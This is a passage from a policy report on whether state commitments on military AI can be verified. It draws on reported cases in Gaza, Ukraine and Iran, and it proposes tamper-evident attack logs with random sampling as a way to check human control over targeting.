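The CCW principles, which all four accepted by consensus, include human responsibility for decisions on using weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

In 2023 Israel's army said publicly that it used a system called the Gospel to produce targets quickly, and that a person checked its recommendations. The more serious allegations concern Lavender, software that reportedly rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call reported, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in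 the war. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that he was male, although they knew the system was wrong about a tenth of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, up to 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though not everyone on the list was attacked.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot verify this account without records of what the analysts did.

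Even if Israel had endorsed the Declaration before the war, a breach would be hard to prove. Under the Declaration, states should use "appropriate care" and train personnel against automation bias. Twenty seconds looks like very little care, but the Declaration sets no minimum, and a government could answer that its officers had been trained. Humanitarian law is stricter because an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If the officers' accounts are accurate, Israel's conduct is much harder to defend under that law than under the Declaration.

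There is no public evidence that the army changed its procedures because of the endorsement. *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, by Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, reports that Israel also took no active part in the UN's June 2026 exchanges on military AI. The paper criticises those exchanges for treating surveillance data as a neutral input, when registering people's biometric data to fill a target list raises privacy and discrimination questions before anyone fires a weapon.

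### Drones in Ukraine

A pilot still chooses the target for most of the drones that Ukraine and Russia call autonomous. The software then locks on and steers the drone for the last stretch, so jamming the radio link no longer protects the target. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, which means an army needs one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. Such a drone may not count as an autonomous weapon under the interpretation that the chair of the CCW experts gave in September 2026, because people chose the target in advance.

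There is less evidence of drones that choose their own targets. *New Scientist* reported in October 2023 that the makers of Ukraine's Saker Scout drone said it had attacked on a small scale without an operator. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself. That claim comes from Russia's enemy, and a computer recovered from a wreck can show what a drone can do, but not how its crew used it.

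Neither Ukraine nor Russia has hidden its interest in autonomous weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous drones were a "logical and inevitable next step". Russia has argued at the UN that each state may choose its own methods of human control, which could also allow such drones.

Ukraine probably did not breach the Declaration. It promised appropriate care, testing and safeguards, but not that an operator would stay in contact with every drone. The final text of the measure on safeguards mentions switching a system off only as an example, so a drone that cannot be recalled once jamming cuts its link does not necessarily fail that measure. Russia promised even less, and it can satisfy the CCW principle on responsibility by holding the officer who ordered the launch responsible.

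Ukraine endorsed the Declaration and Russia did not, yet both have moved towards more autonomous drones as jamming has spread. This suggests that battlefield pressure mattered more than the endorsement. The endorsement may still have led Ukraine to test its drones more carefully or restrict them more near civilians, as it promised, but outsiders can observe testing and restrictions much less easily than the drones themselves.

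### The strikes on Iran

The United States attacked Iran together with Israel in February 2026, shortly after declining to endorse the A Coruña text. American forces used Maven software to help identify targets. According to GAO, Maven detects and identifies objects in images and video, and points analysts to unusual activity. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, confirmed in March that his forces were using AI tools to sort through data in seconds. He said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

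Other accounts are less certain. Pearson writes in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* that the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was "reportedly" based on real-time location analysis. That could mean anything from software that found him to software that only organised reports from spies.

A strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 150 people, according to Iranian officials. American newspapers reported in March that military investigators' early findings pointed to outdated targeting data. It is not publicly known whether AI was involved. If software recommended the building from an old record, an officer's approval would have been little protection unless someone also checked that the record was current. If people chose the building without AI, the mistake was an ordinary intelligence failure.

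If Cooper's assurance is accurate, the United States met most of the commitments it had endorsed. The Seoul text calls for human judgement and control over the use of force, and a person who makes the final decision appears to provide both. None of the texts specifies how long that person should take or what information they should see. The public evidence would therefore look much the same whether the United States kept its promises in full or approved targets almost automatically.

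### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

There is better evidence about whether states kept an older promise. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. Like the AI statements, this was a political commitment without inspectors or legal penalties, but it differed in prohibiting something outsiders could detect. Hackers leave traces in the networks they break into, and companies pay security firms to find them.

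One of those firms, FireEye, published its count in *Red Line Drawn* in June 2016. It had recorded 262 intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests. Most of the victims were American. The number of networks under attack fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

The fall of more than 80 per cent began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it. FireEye pointed to several earlier causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which probably left officers less freedom to hack companies for private profit. The United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014, and was threatening sanctions in the summer of 2015. The agreement may still have helped to sustain the decline by giving both leaders something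 to lose.

The count may also exaggerate the fall, because FireEye could record only the intrusions it noticed. Chinese hacking was moving from military units to the more careful hackers of the Ministry of State Security, whose intrusions may have been harder to detect. CrowdStrike, another security firm, reported attempts to hack American technology and drug companies within weeks of the agreement.

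The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign that they linked to the Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less to gain from keeping the promise. The hackers may also have finished adapting to the military reforms, in which case the lull would have ended even without a trade war.

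The wording also left some room for argument. The agreement covered only theft intended to help companies compete, so a government could steal a jet engine design and say it was for its air force. American officials could still accuse China of a breach because they could point to the stolen files, the companies that owned them and the dates of the theft. Such evidence may be harder to get for military AI. If an officer in a targeting centre approves a strike after 20 seconds, the only record of that decision is likely to belong to the army that carried out the strike.

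## How a commitment could be made checkable

An army's own records can be good evidence for other governments if the army cannot change them afterwards. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed using such records to check after an attack that a person had ordered it. Gubrud and Altmann had concluded that inspectors could hardly ever prove that a weapon had no autonomous mode. Both belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists who wanted a treaty against autonomous weapons.

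A commitment is verifiable if another state could detect a breach with reasonable probability. Detection has to be likely enough that cheating is not worth the risk, but it does not have to be certain.

### Why inspectors cannot see autonomy

A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be fairly easy to verify, because inspectors could look for gun mounts, bomb bays and the absence of a cockpit. But about 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up soon, as Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible*. A realistic treaty would have to allow remotely controlled drones and prohibit those that choose their own targets, but the same aircraft can operate either way. Gubrud and Altmann wrote that converting one kind into the other could be as simple as throwing a software switch.

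Inspectors could ask to read the software, but armed forces would consider this much too intrusive. Even if they agreed, they could upload a different version soon after the inspectors left.

Inspectors might not understand what they read, either. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), inspectors could distinguish missile types by measuring their neutron emissions. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), nobody has a comparable measurement for AI. Researchers are trying to explain how neural networks work, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. A US national commission called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", though it recommended looking for ways to verify it.

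Gubrud and Altmann were more hopeful about large programmes, because they expected powerful autonomous weapons to need long trials in autonomous mode, which a state would struggle to hide. This is probably still true of swarms that attack warships, but it is less true of small drones, which engineers can test in a simulator or an ordinary field.

### Transparency against security

States could overcome some of these problems by giving inspectors unlimited access. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why they seldom do. In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. Let λ be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the other state detects it if it has not yet succeeded. Let *S* be the reward for compliance that the cheating state would lose, *G* its gain from success and *k* the cost of the programme.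 If we ignore the discounting of future payoffs, cheating does not pay when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain. If *S* is 10, *G* is 30, *k* is 1 and the programme has a 10 per cent chance of success, the other state needs only an 11 per cent chance of detecting the programme. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent and nothing else changes, the required chance of detection rises to about 38 per cent. States can add autonomy to an existing drone quickly, so other states would need to monitor them closely.

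The problem may be worse than the formula suggests. Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone learns at once when a state has successfully armed, because the state will want to use its new strength in bargaining. But a state with a hidden autonomous mode might prefer to surprise its enemy in a war.

Monitoring must also be safe for the state that accepts it. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. If they learn too much, their government may prefer attacking to keeping the agreement. A deal is therefore possible only if some level of access is high enough to deter cheating but low enough not to invite an attack. Coe and Vaynman show that without this conflict between transparency and security, the two states could always find a level of monitoring that worked.

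Their account of Iraq shows how badly a state's obstruction of inspectors can be misread. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to overthrow him, reportedly using inspection visits to contact people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide. Similarly, a state that turns away visitors from its military AI laboratories may be cheating, or it may only be afraid of the visitors.

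In the INF negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them itself. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At a Soviet missile factory, they could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without learning the design of other missiles.

Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. They rely partly on officials' private writings, for which the record is good in Britain and the United States but thinner in the Soviet Union. Their argument seems to apply strongly to targeting software, because an inspector who learned that a drone recognises tanks mainly by their turrets could tell his own army to cover the turrets.

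### What kind of promise can be checked

The access outsiders need to check a commitment depends on what the state has promised. Human Rights Watch (2026) listed the components of human control in a draft that CCW experts considered in September. They include one promise about procedure, two about the weapon's properties and one about how armies use it.

| What the promise concerns | Example from the draft | What outsiders could examine | What they still would not know |
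|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | A responsible chain of command oversees the weapon | Published orders, named offices, training courses | Whether officers follow the orders |
| Properties of the system | Only a person can change its targets or mission, and someone can deactivate it | Demonstrations and tests | Whether the army has changed the software since |
| Conduct in use | Limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks | Records of attacks | Whether the records are true and complete |

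Procedures are the easiest to check, and checking them reveals the fewest secrets, but an army can have excellent procedures and ignore them. Conduct matters most to the people under attack, but it is also what armies have the most reason to hide.

### Reviews and tests

A government could publish more about its weapons reviews without describing the weapons. It could list the systems it has reviewed, the date of each review and the standard it applied. The date matters because engineers may have changed the software since the review. Software that learns also needs far more testing than traditional reviews involved, as the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* explains.

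Two American bills from June 2026 would make some of this public. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) would give the Pentagon's testing chief 18 months to publish standards for testing AI in autonomous weapons. The chief would have to certify any weapon that can choose and attack targets unsupervised before the armed forces fielded it, and its makers would have to retest it after any significant software update. Outsiders would then know what kind of test a weapon had passed, but not its score. The reliability of the certificates would also depend on the testing chief's office, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

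U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) would require the Pentagon to publish any change to its AI principles at least 30 days before it took effect. This is a small commitment, but anyone could check whether the Pentagon kept it. The bill would allow much less public scrutiny of the weapons themselves, since only cleared Pentagon staff could audit their technology.

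Foreign observers could learn about a weapon's properties by watching a trial. Schiff's bill would bar an uncrewed weapon that has lost contact with its operators from attacking targets that nobody had selected. An army could demonstrate compliance by jamming its own drone over a range full of dummy tanks, without showing the observers any code. Like the sensor at the Soviet factory gate, the trial would reveal little beyond what the observers needed to check.

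Observers would need to watch many flights. If a drone broke the rule one time in 20, a single flight would probably show no violation, but 59 flights would have a 95 per cent chance of showing at least one. The flights would also have to resemble combat. Kelly's bill calls for an independent team to attack each weapon with jamming, false signals and other methods, which is a better test than flying in calm conditions on a familiar range. Even then, observers would learn only about the software the drone was running at the time.

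### Visits and other confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as visits or exchanges of information, that states take to reduce mistrust. They rarely prove compliance, but they can make later deception harder. Altmann suggests that states exchange photographs and measurements of their remotely controlled weapons, as European states do for tanks under the Vienna Document. He also suggests that they let foreigners watch exercises. A photograph can't show whether a drone is autonomous, but an observer who counts 200 drones attacking separately and eight people at the controls has good reason to ask how the drones are controlled.

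Experts in unofficial talks can work out what two armies might safely show each other before either government has to commit itself. In February 2026 UNIDIR and CISS, the centre at Tsinghua University, discussed good practices for confidence-building measures on military AI, drawing on CISS's long-running dialogue with American experts at the Brookings Institution.

In *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, a 2026 policy brief, Arguello argues that cooperation should first make states less opaque and more predictable to one another, without trying to force trust where there is none. She also wants buyers to check, before they sign a contract, whether they can audit the system. A small country has more leverage over a supplier at that point than it will ever have over a rival. It also can't share records that its supplier's software doesn't keep.

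Formal inspections can go further, but states may hesitate to use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but none ever has, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Demanding one amounts to a public accusation. Choosing sites or records at random avoids this because selection implies no suspicion.

Inspections of data centres, a popular idea for civilian AI, would be less useful here. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes them as possible with current technology, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. They could help enforce limits on the largest AI models. But a drone can run its targeting software on a small onboard computer, so a data centre inspector would never see it in use.

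### Incident reports

Kelly's bill would also create a central database of reports on failures and near misses, modelled on the systems airlines use. Staff would have to report any case in which a weapon selected a target against its commander's intent, even if the weapon never fired. A Senate committee has included a similar database in its draft of the annual defence bill. Under Kelly's version, the lessons would circulate inside the Pentagon and Congress would get classified briefings twice a year. Other governments would get nothing, although the Pentagon could give them a summary at little risk.

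*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries share anonymous reporting channels, so that they can learn about accidents without exposing sensitive details. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers and letting an international body interview people who work on AI projects. Software is easy to hide, but the engineers who write it and the officers who use it know what it does. Interviews and whistleblowing would work much less well in a police state, where an engineer may be too frightened to talk.

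Incident reports are useful for safety but unreliable for comparing countries. Suppose one army reports 40 incidents in a year and another reports none. The first may have worse weapons, or its officers may report more honestly. If diplomats treat every report as an admission of guilt, the first army will soon stop reporting incidents.

### How a tamper-evident log works

Gubrud and Altmann's scheme uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any computer file into a short code. Changing even one bit of the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. A state can therefore hand over the code immediately and keep the file secret, but it cannot secretly edit the file later.

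The scheme has five steps:

1. When an operator selects a target and orders an attack, the control station records the operator's screen and hands, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to everyone, stores a hash of this record and the time.
3. The control station sends its code to a second glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fired.
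4. An international organisation collects the codes during periodic inspections, while the state keeps the records.
5. If questions arise about an attack, the organisation asks for the record, computes the hash again and compares the two codes.

The time on the control station's code must be earlier than the time of firing, or the order cannot have caused the attack. Finding the code on the weapon shows that the station and the weapon were in contact.

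In Altmann's 2024 version, the organisation could collect codes through a secure connection and would ask for records only months later, when they would no longer help an enemy. It could select attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones, such as those in which a weapon reacted faster than a person could. Altmann thinks the extra cost would be negligible because armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks. He also suggests that states could try the scheme before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes.

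### What a random sample can find

Suppose a state carries out 10,000 attacks in a year under a rule that a person must approve each target. It publishes a hash of every record. A year later, outsiders choose 100 of the records at random and the state opens them. If 2 per cent of all the records show a breach, the chance that any one record looks clean is 0.98, and the chance that the sample contains at least one breach is

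1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

The outsiders would therefore have an 87 per cent chance of catching the state while seeing only 1 per cent of its records. They would have to choose the sample after the state published the hashes, because otherwise the state could alter the chosen records before hashing them.

| Share of records that show a breach | 50 records opened | 100 records opened | 300 records opened |
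|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 2% | 64% | 87% | Over 99% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |

Sampling is a good way to detect frequent breaches, but it can easily miss a rare one. If a sample of 100 contained no breaches, that would be strong evidence that the breach rate was below about 3 per cent. It would be very weak evidence that no single terrible strike had occurred, and investigators would have to request such a strike specifically.

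The state could also leave attacks out of its records. In the example, 200 of the 10,000 records show a breach. If the state never logs 190 of those attacks, only ten bad records remain among 9,810, and the chance of finding one in a sample of 100 falls from 87 to about 10 per cent. Outsiders could counter this by asking for the records of strikes they already know about from satellite images, witnesses or videos. The state would then have to explain any missing records. This would not help with a strike in a remote area that nobody filmed.

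False records are a harder problem. A hash shows that nobody has changed a file since the state made it, but the file could have been false from the start. For example, an army could have an actor press the buttons while a computer made the decisions. To prevent this, Gubrud and Altmann propose placing glass boxes at both ends and having inspectors check them. But Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically and engineers have yet to develop and test the system.

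Even an accurate record may not settle whether a person exercised judgement. It might show that an officer approved a target after 20 seconds, as Israeli officers reportedly did in Gaza, but whether that is a breach depends on the rule. Gubrud and Altmann wanted commanders to decide without relying on a machine's assessment, which would rule out most current targeting software. A state willing to use such software could set a looser but still measurable standard, such as requiring the officer to open the original image before approving the target.

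A weapon that destroys itself in an attack also destroys its glass box, so Altmann would have it send its data to the control station beforehand. Jamming can block that transmission. Some drones in Ukraine steer themselves once jamming cuts the link, so logs could show what the pilot chose but not what the drone did in its final seconds.

The codes may also reveal how often the army attacked and when, because each code comes with a time. Gubrud and Altmann's claim that a thief who stole the codes would get only "strings of gibberish" does not account for these times. The state could reduce the risk by publishing one combined code for each month, built so that the state can still open single records later.

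### Newer proposals

Since 2025, researchers have looked for ways to check software without reading it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests saving the logs of AI systems and using "zero-knowledge" code review, in which a state proves that a program has some property without revealing the program. Such a review would suit military software well, but it is not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that earlier systems for such proofs do not hide a model's architecture, which developers often treat as highly sensitive. The state would also have to show that the weapon was running the version of the program covered by the proof.

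Log-keeping has made more progress in domestic politics. Kelly's and Schiff's bills would both require American weapons to record target data, decision logic and the operator's actions in enough detail for a later review. The Senate committee's draft defence bill has a similar provision, though it may not pass Congress. None of these texts would let foreigners see the records. But if the Pentagon already had to keep these records, publishing their hashes would be a fairly small step.

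### A promise that outsiders can check alone

Other countries can check some promises without logs or inspectors. In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly up from Earth and hit a satellite. Five months earlier, Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites this way, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. Several countries have radars that can follow such debris and work out roughly when the satellite broke up, so if the United States broke its promise, its rivals would know within days.

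The US pledge not to destroy satellites in missile tests is no more binding than the Political Declaration on military AI, and the United States gave up little by making it. It had already shown in 2008 that it could shoot down a satellite, and it may still keep its missiles and test them without hitting anything. But the pledge is precise, and a breach would be obvious because destroying a satellite leaves debris in orbit. Its drafters chose not to restrict the possession of missiles, which is much harder to monitor.

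Coe and Vaynman find the same preference in older agreements. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, and the British Admiralty thought inspections unnecessary because spies and newspapers would notice one being built. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain refused such inspections partly because they would have exposed how few weapons it had.

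Military AI has no obvious equivalent of a cloud of debris. One way to make a commitment checkable is to limit a broader class of behaviour that outsiders can see. Two navies could agree to keep all armed uncrewed boats and aircraft a fixed distance from each other's crewed ships, whether or not a person was controlling them. Radar operators could measure the distance without knowing anything about the software. The rule would also restrict remotely controlled craft, which may be quite safe. It would reduce the risk of an accidental clash at sea but would not protect civilians in a city.

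### Paragraph 18, rewritten

Paragraph 18 of *Pathways to Action*, the 2026 text from REAIM, asks for audit trails and incident reporting, but no state has to show its records to anyone. A checkable version, which no government has proposed, might read:

Each endorsing state will:

1. publish a list of the AI-enabled weapons and targeting systems it covers by this commitment, and its rule for what a person must decide before each attack;
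2. record, for every attack with those systems, what the operator saw and ordered, when, and who was responsible;
3. deposit a hash of each record with an agreed custodian within seven days;
4. show examiners, each year, 100 records that the custodian draws at random from those more than a year old, or all of them if there are fewer;
5. report within 60 days any attack on a target that its rule did not allow;
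6. accept publication of how many of the records were complete, missing or in breach of its rule.

This version is narrower than the original, which covers a system's whole life from design to disposal. It also lets each state write its own rule. A state that wanted to use autonomous drones could require an officer to set their area and time limit, and the record would have to show those settings. Other governments would learn what the rule was and roughly how often the army broke it, though the commitment would not make a weak rule stronger. Under another paragraph of *Pathways to Action*, an army should test a system for "defined use cases". Examiners could also check whether the army had used the system outside those cases.

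A state could object that some records are too sensitive to show, but letting it withhold even a few would ruin the test. If 2 per cent of the records show a breach, a sample of 100 will contain two bad ones on average. If the state could withhold five, it could hide every bad record more than 98 per cent of the time. It would be better to let the state show sensitive records on its own premises, with irrelevant details blurred, and to count any record it still refuses to show as missing.

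The cost would be small if Altmann is right about the technology, though the state would also have to pay staff to prepare the records. The other drawbacks are more serious. Examiners would learn something about the army's tactics and sensors, even from year-old records. A one-year delay may also be too short, because some wars last for years. The records could become evidence in war crimes trials, and rivals would use an honest report of three breaches as propaganda.

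These burdens would fall most heavily on an army that approves targets carelessly, so making the commitment would be evidence that a state's army is careful. Because even a careful army would have to reveal some secrets, a few states that intend restraint would also decline to make it.

The arrangement would also depend on whether states trusted the custodian and the examiners. Coe and Vaynman point out that a neutral monitor could in principle avoid the conflict between transparency and security by reporting only whether a state had complied. But states may suspect that the monitor is biased or that spies have infiltrated it, as US spies reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq. The custodian would be easier to trust than the examiners because it would hold only codes.

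A summit host that insisted on all this would lose most of its endorsers, but it could offer the commitment as an optional annex. A few allies could begin with records from exercises, which are much less sensitive than those from combat, to test whether the system works. A state that later extended the commitment to real attacks would give others far better evidence than its signature on the main text.

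### When demands for verification block a norm

Governments would have fewer useful rules if they had always insisted on verification. Gubrud and Altmann point to the bans on expanding ("dumdum") bullets, on weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, and on blinding lasers. None of these bans has a system for checking compliance, yet states regularly respect them. The landmine treaty relies heavily on a monitor run by campaign groups.

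Altmann writes that governments have sometimes called an agreement unverifiable to avoid arguing openly against arms control. Verification was a major issue in 1999, when the US Senate rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests. The government then commissioned scientific studies of the technical questions, which appeared in 2002 and 2012, but the United States still has not ratified the treaty. Better answers about verification may not change a government's position if its real objection is to something else. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the related point that both sides must be open to some deal before it is worth working out how to enforce one.

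The successful unverified bans, though, covered weapons that armies lost little by giving up and that cause wounds doctors can often recognise. Autonomous weapons may be very valuable in war, and a victim's injuries do not show whether a person or a computer chose the target. The treaty banning biological weapons is a more worrying precedent. It also has no formal verification, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes it as "notoriously violated".

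A norm needs more verification when cheating is more tempting. Governments can reasonably accept an unverified promise to train operators, because an army that trains its operators badly mostly hurts itself. They have much more reason to ask for evidence before giving up a weapon that a rival could secretly keep. Gubrud and Altmann wanted states to renounce autonomous weapons first and add detailed limits later, without waiting for a perfect verification system. That order makes sense if the first promise does not leave any state dangerously exposed.

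Other governments can also test whether a demand for verification is serious. They can ask a state that calls a rule unverifiable what evidence would satisfy it and whether it would provide the same evidence about its own forces. A state with a sincere concern should be able to describe that evidence and has good reason to agree to a small trial, perhaps using records from a single exercise.
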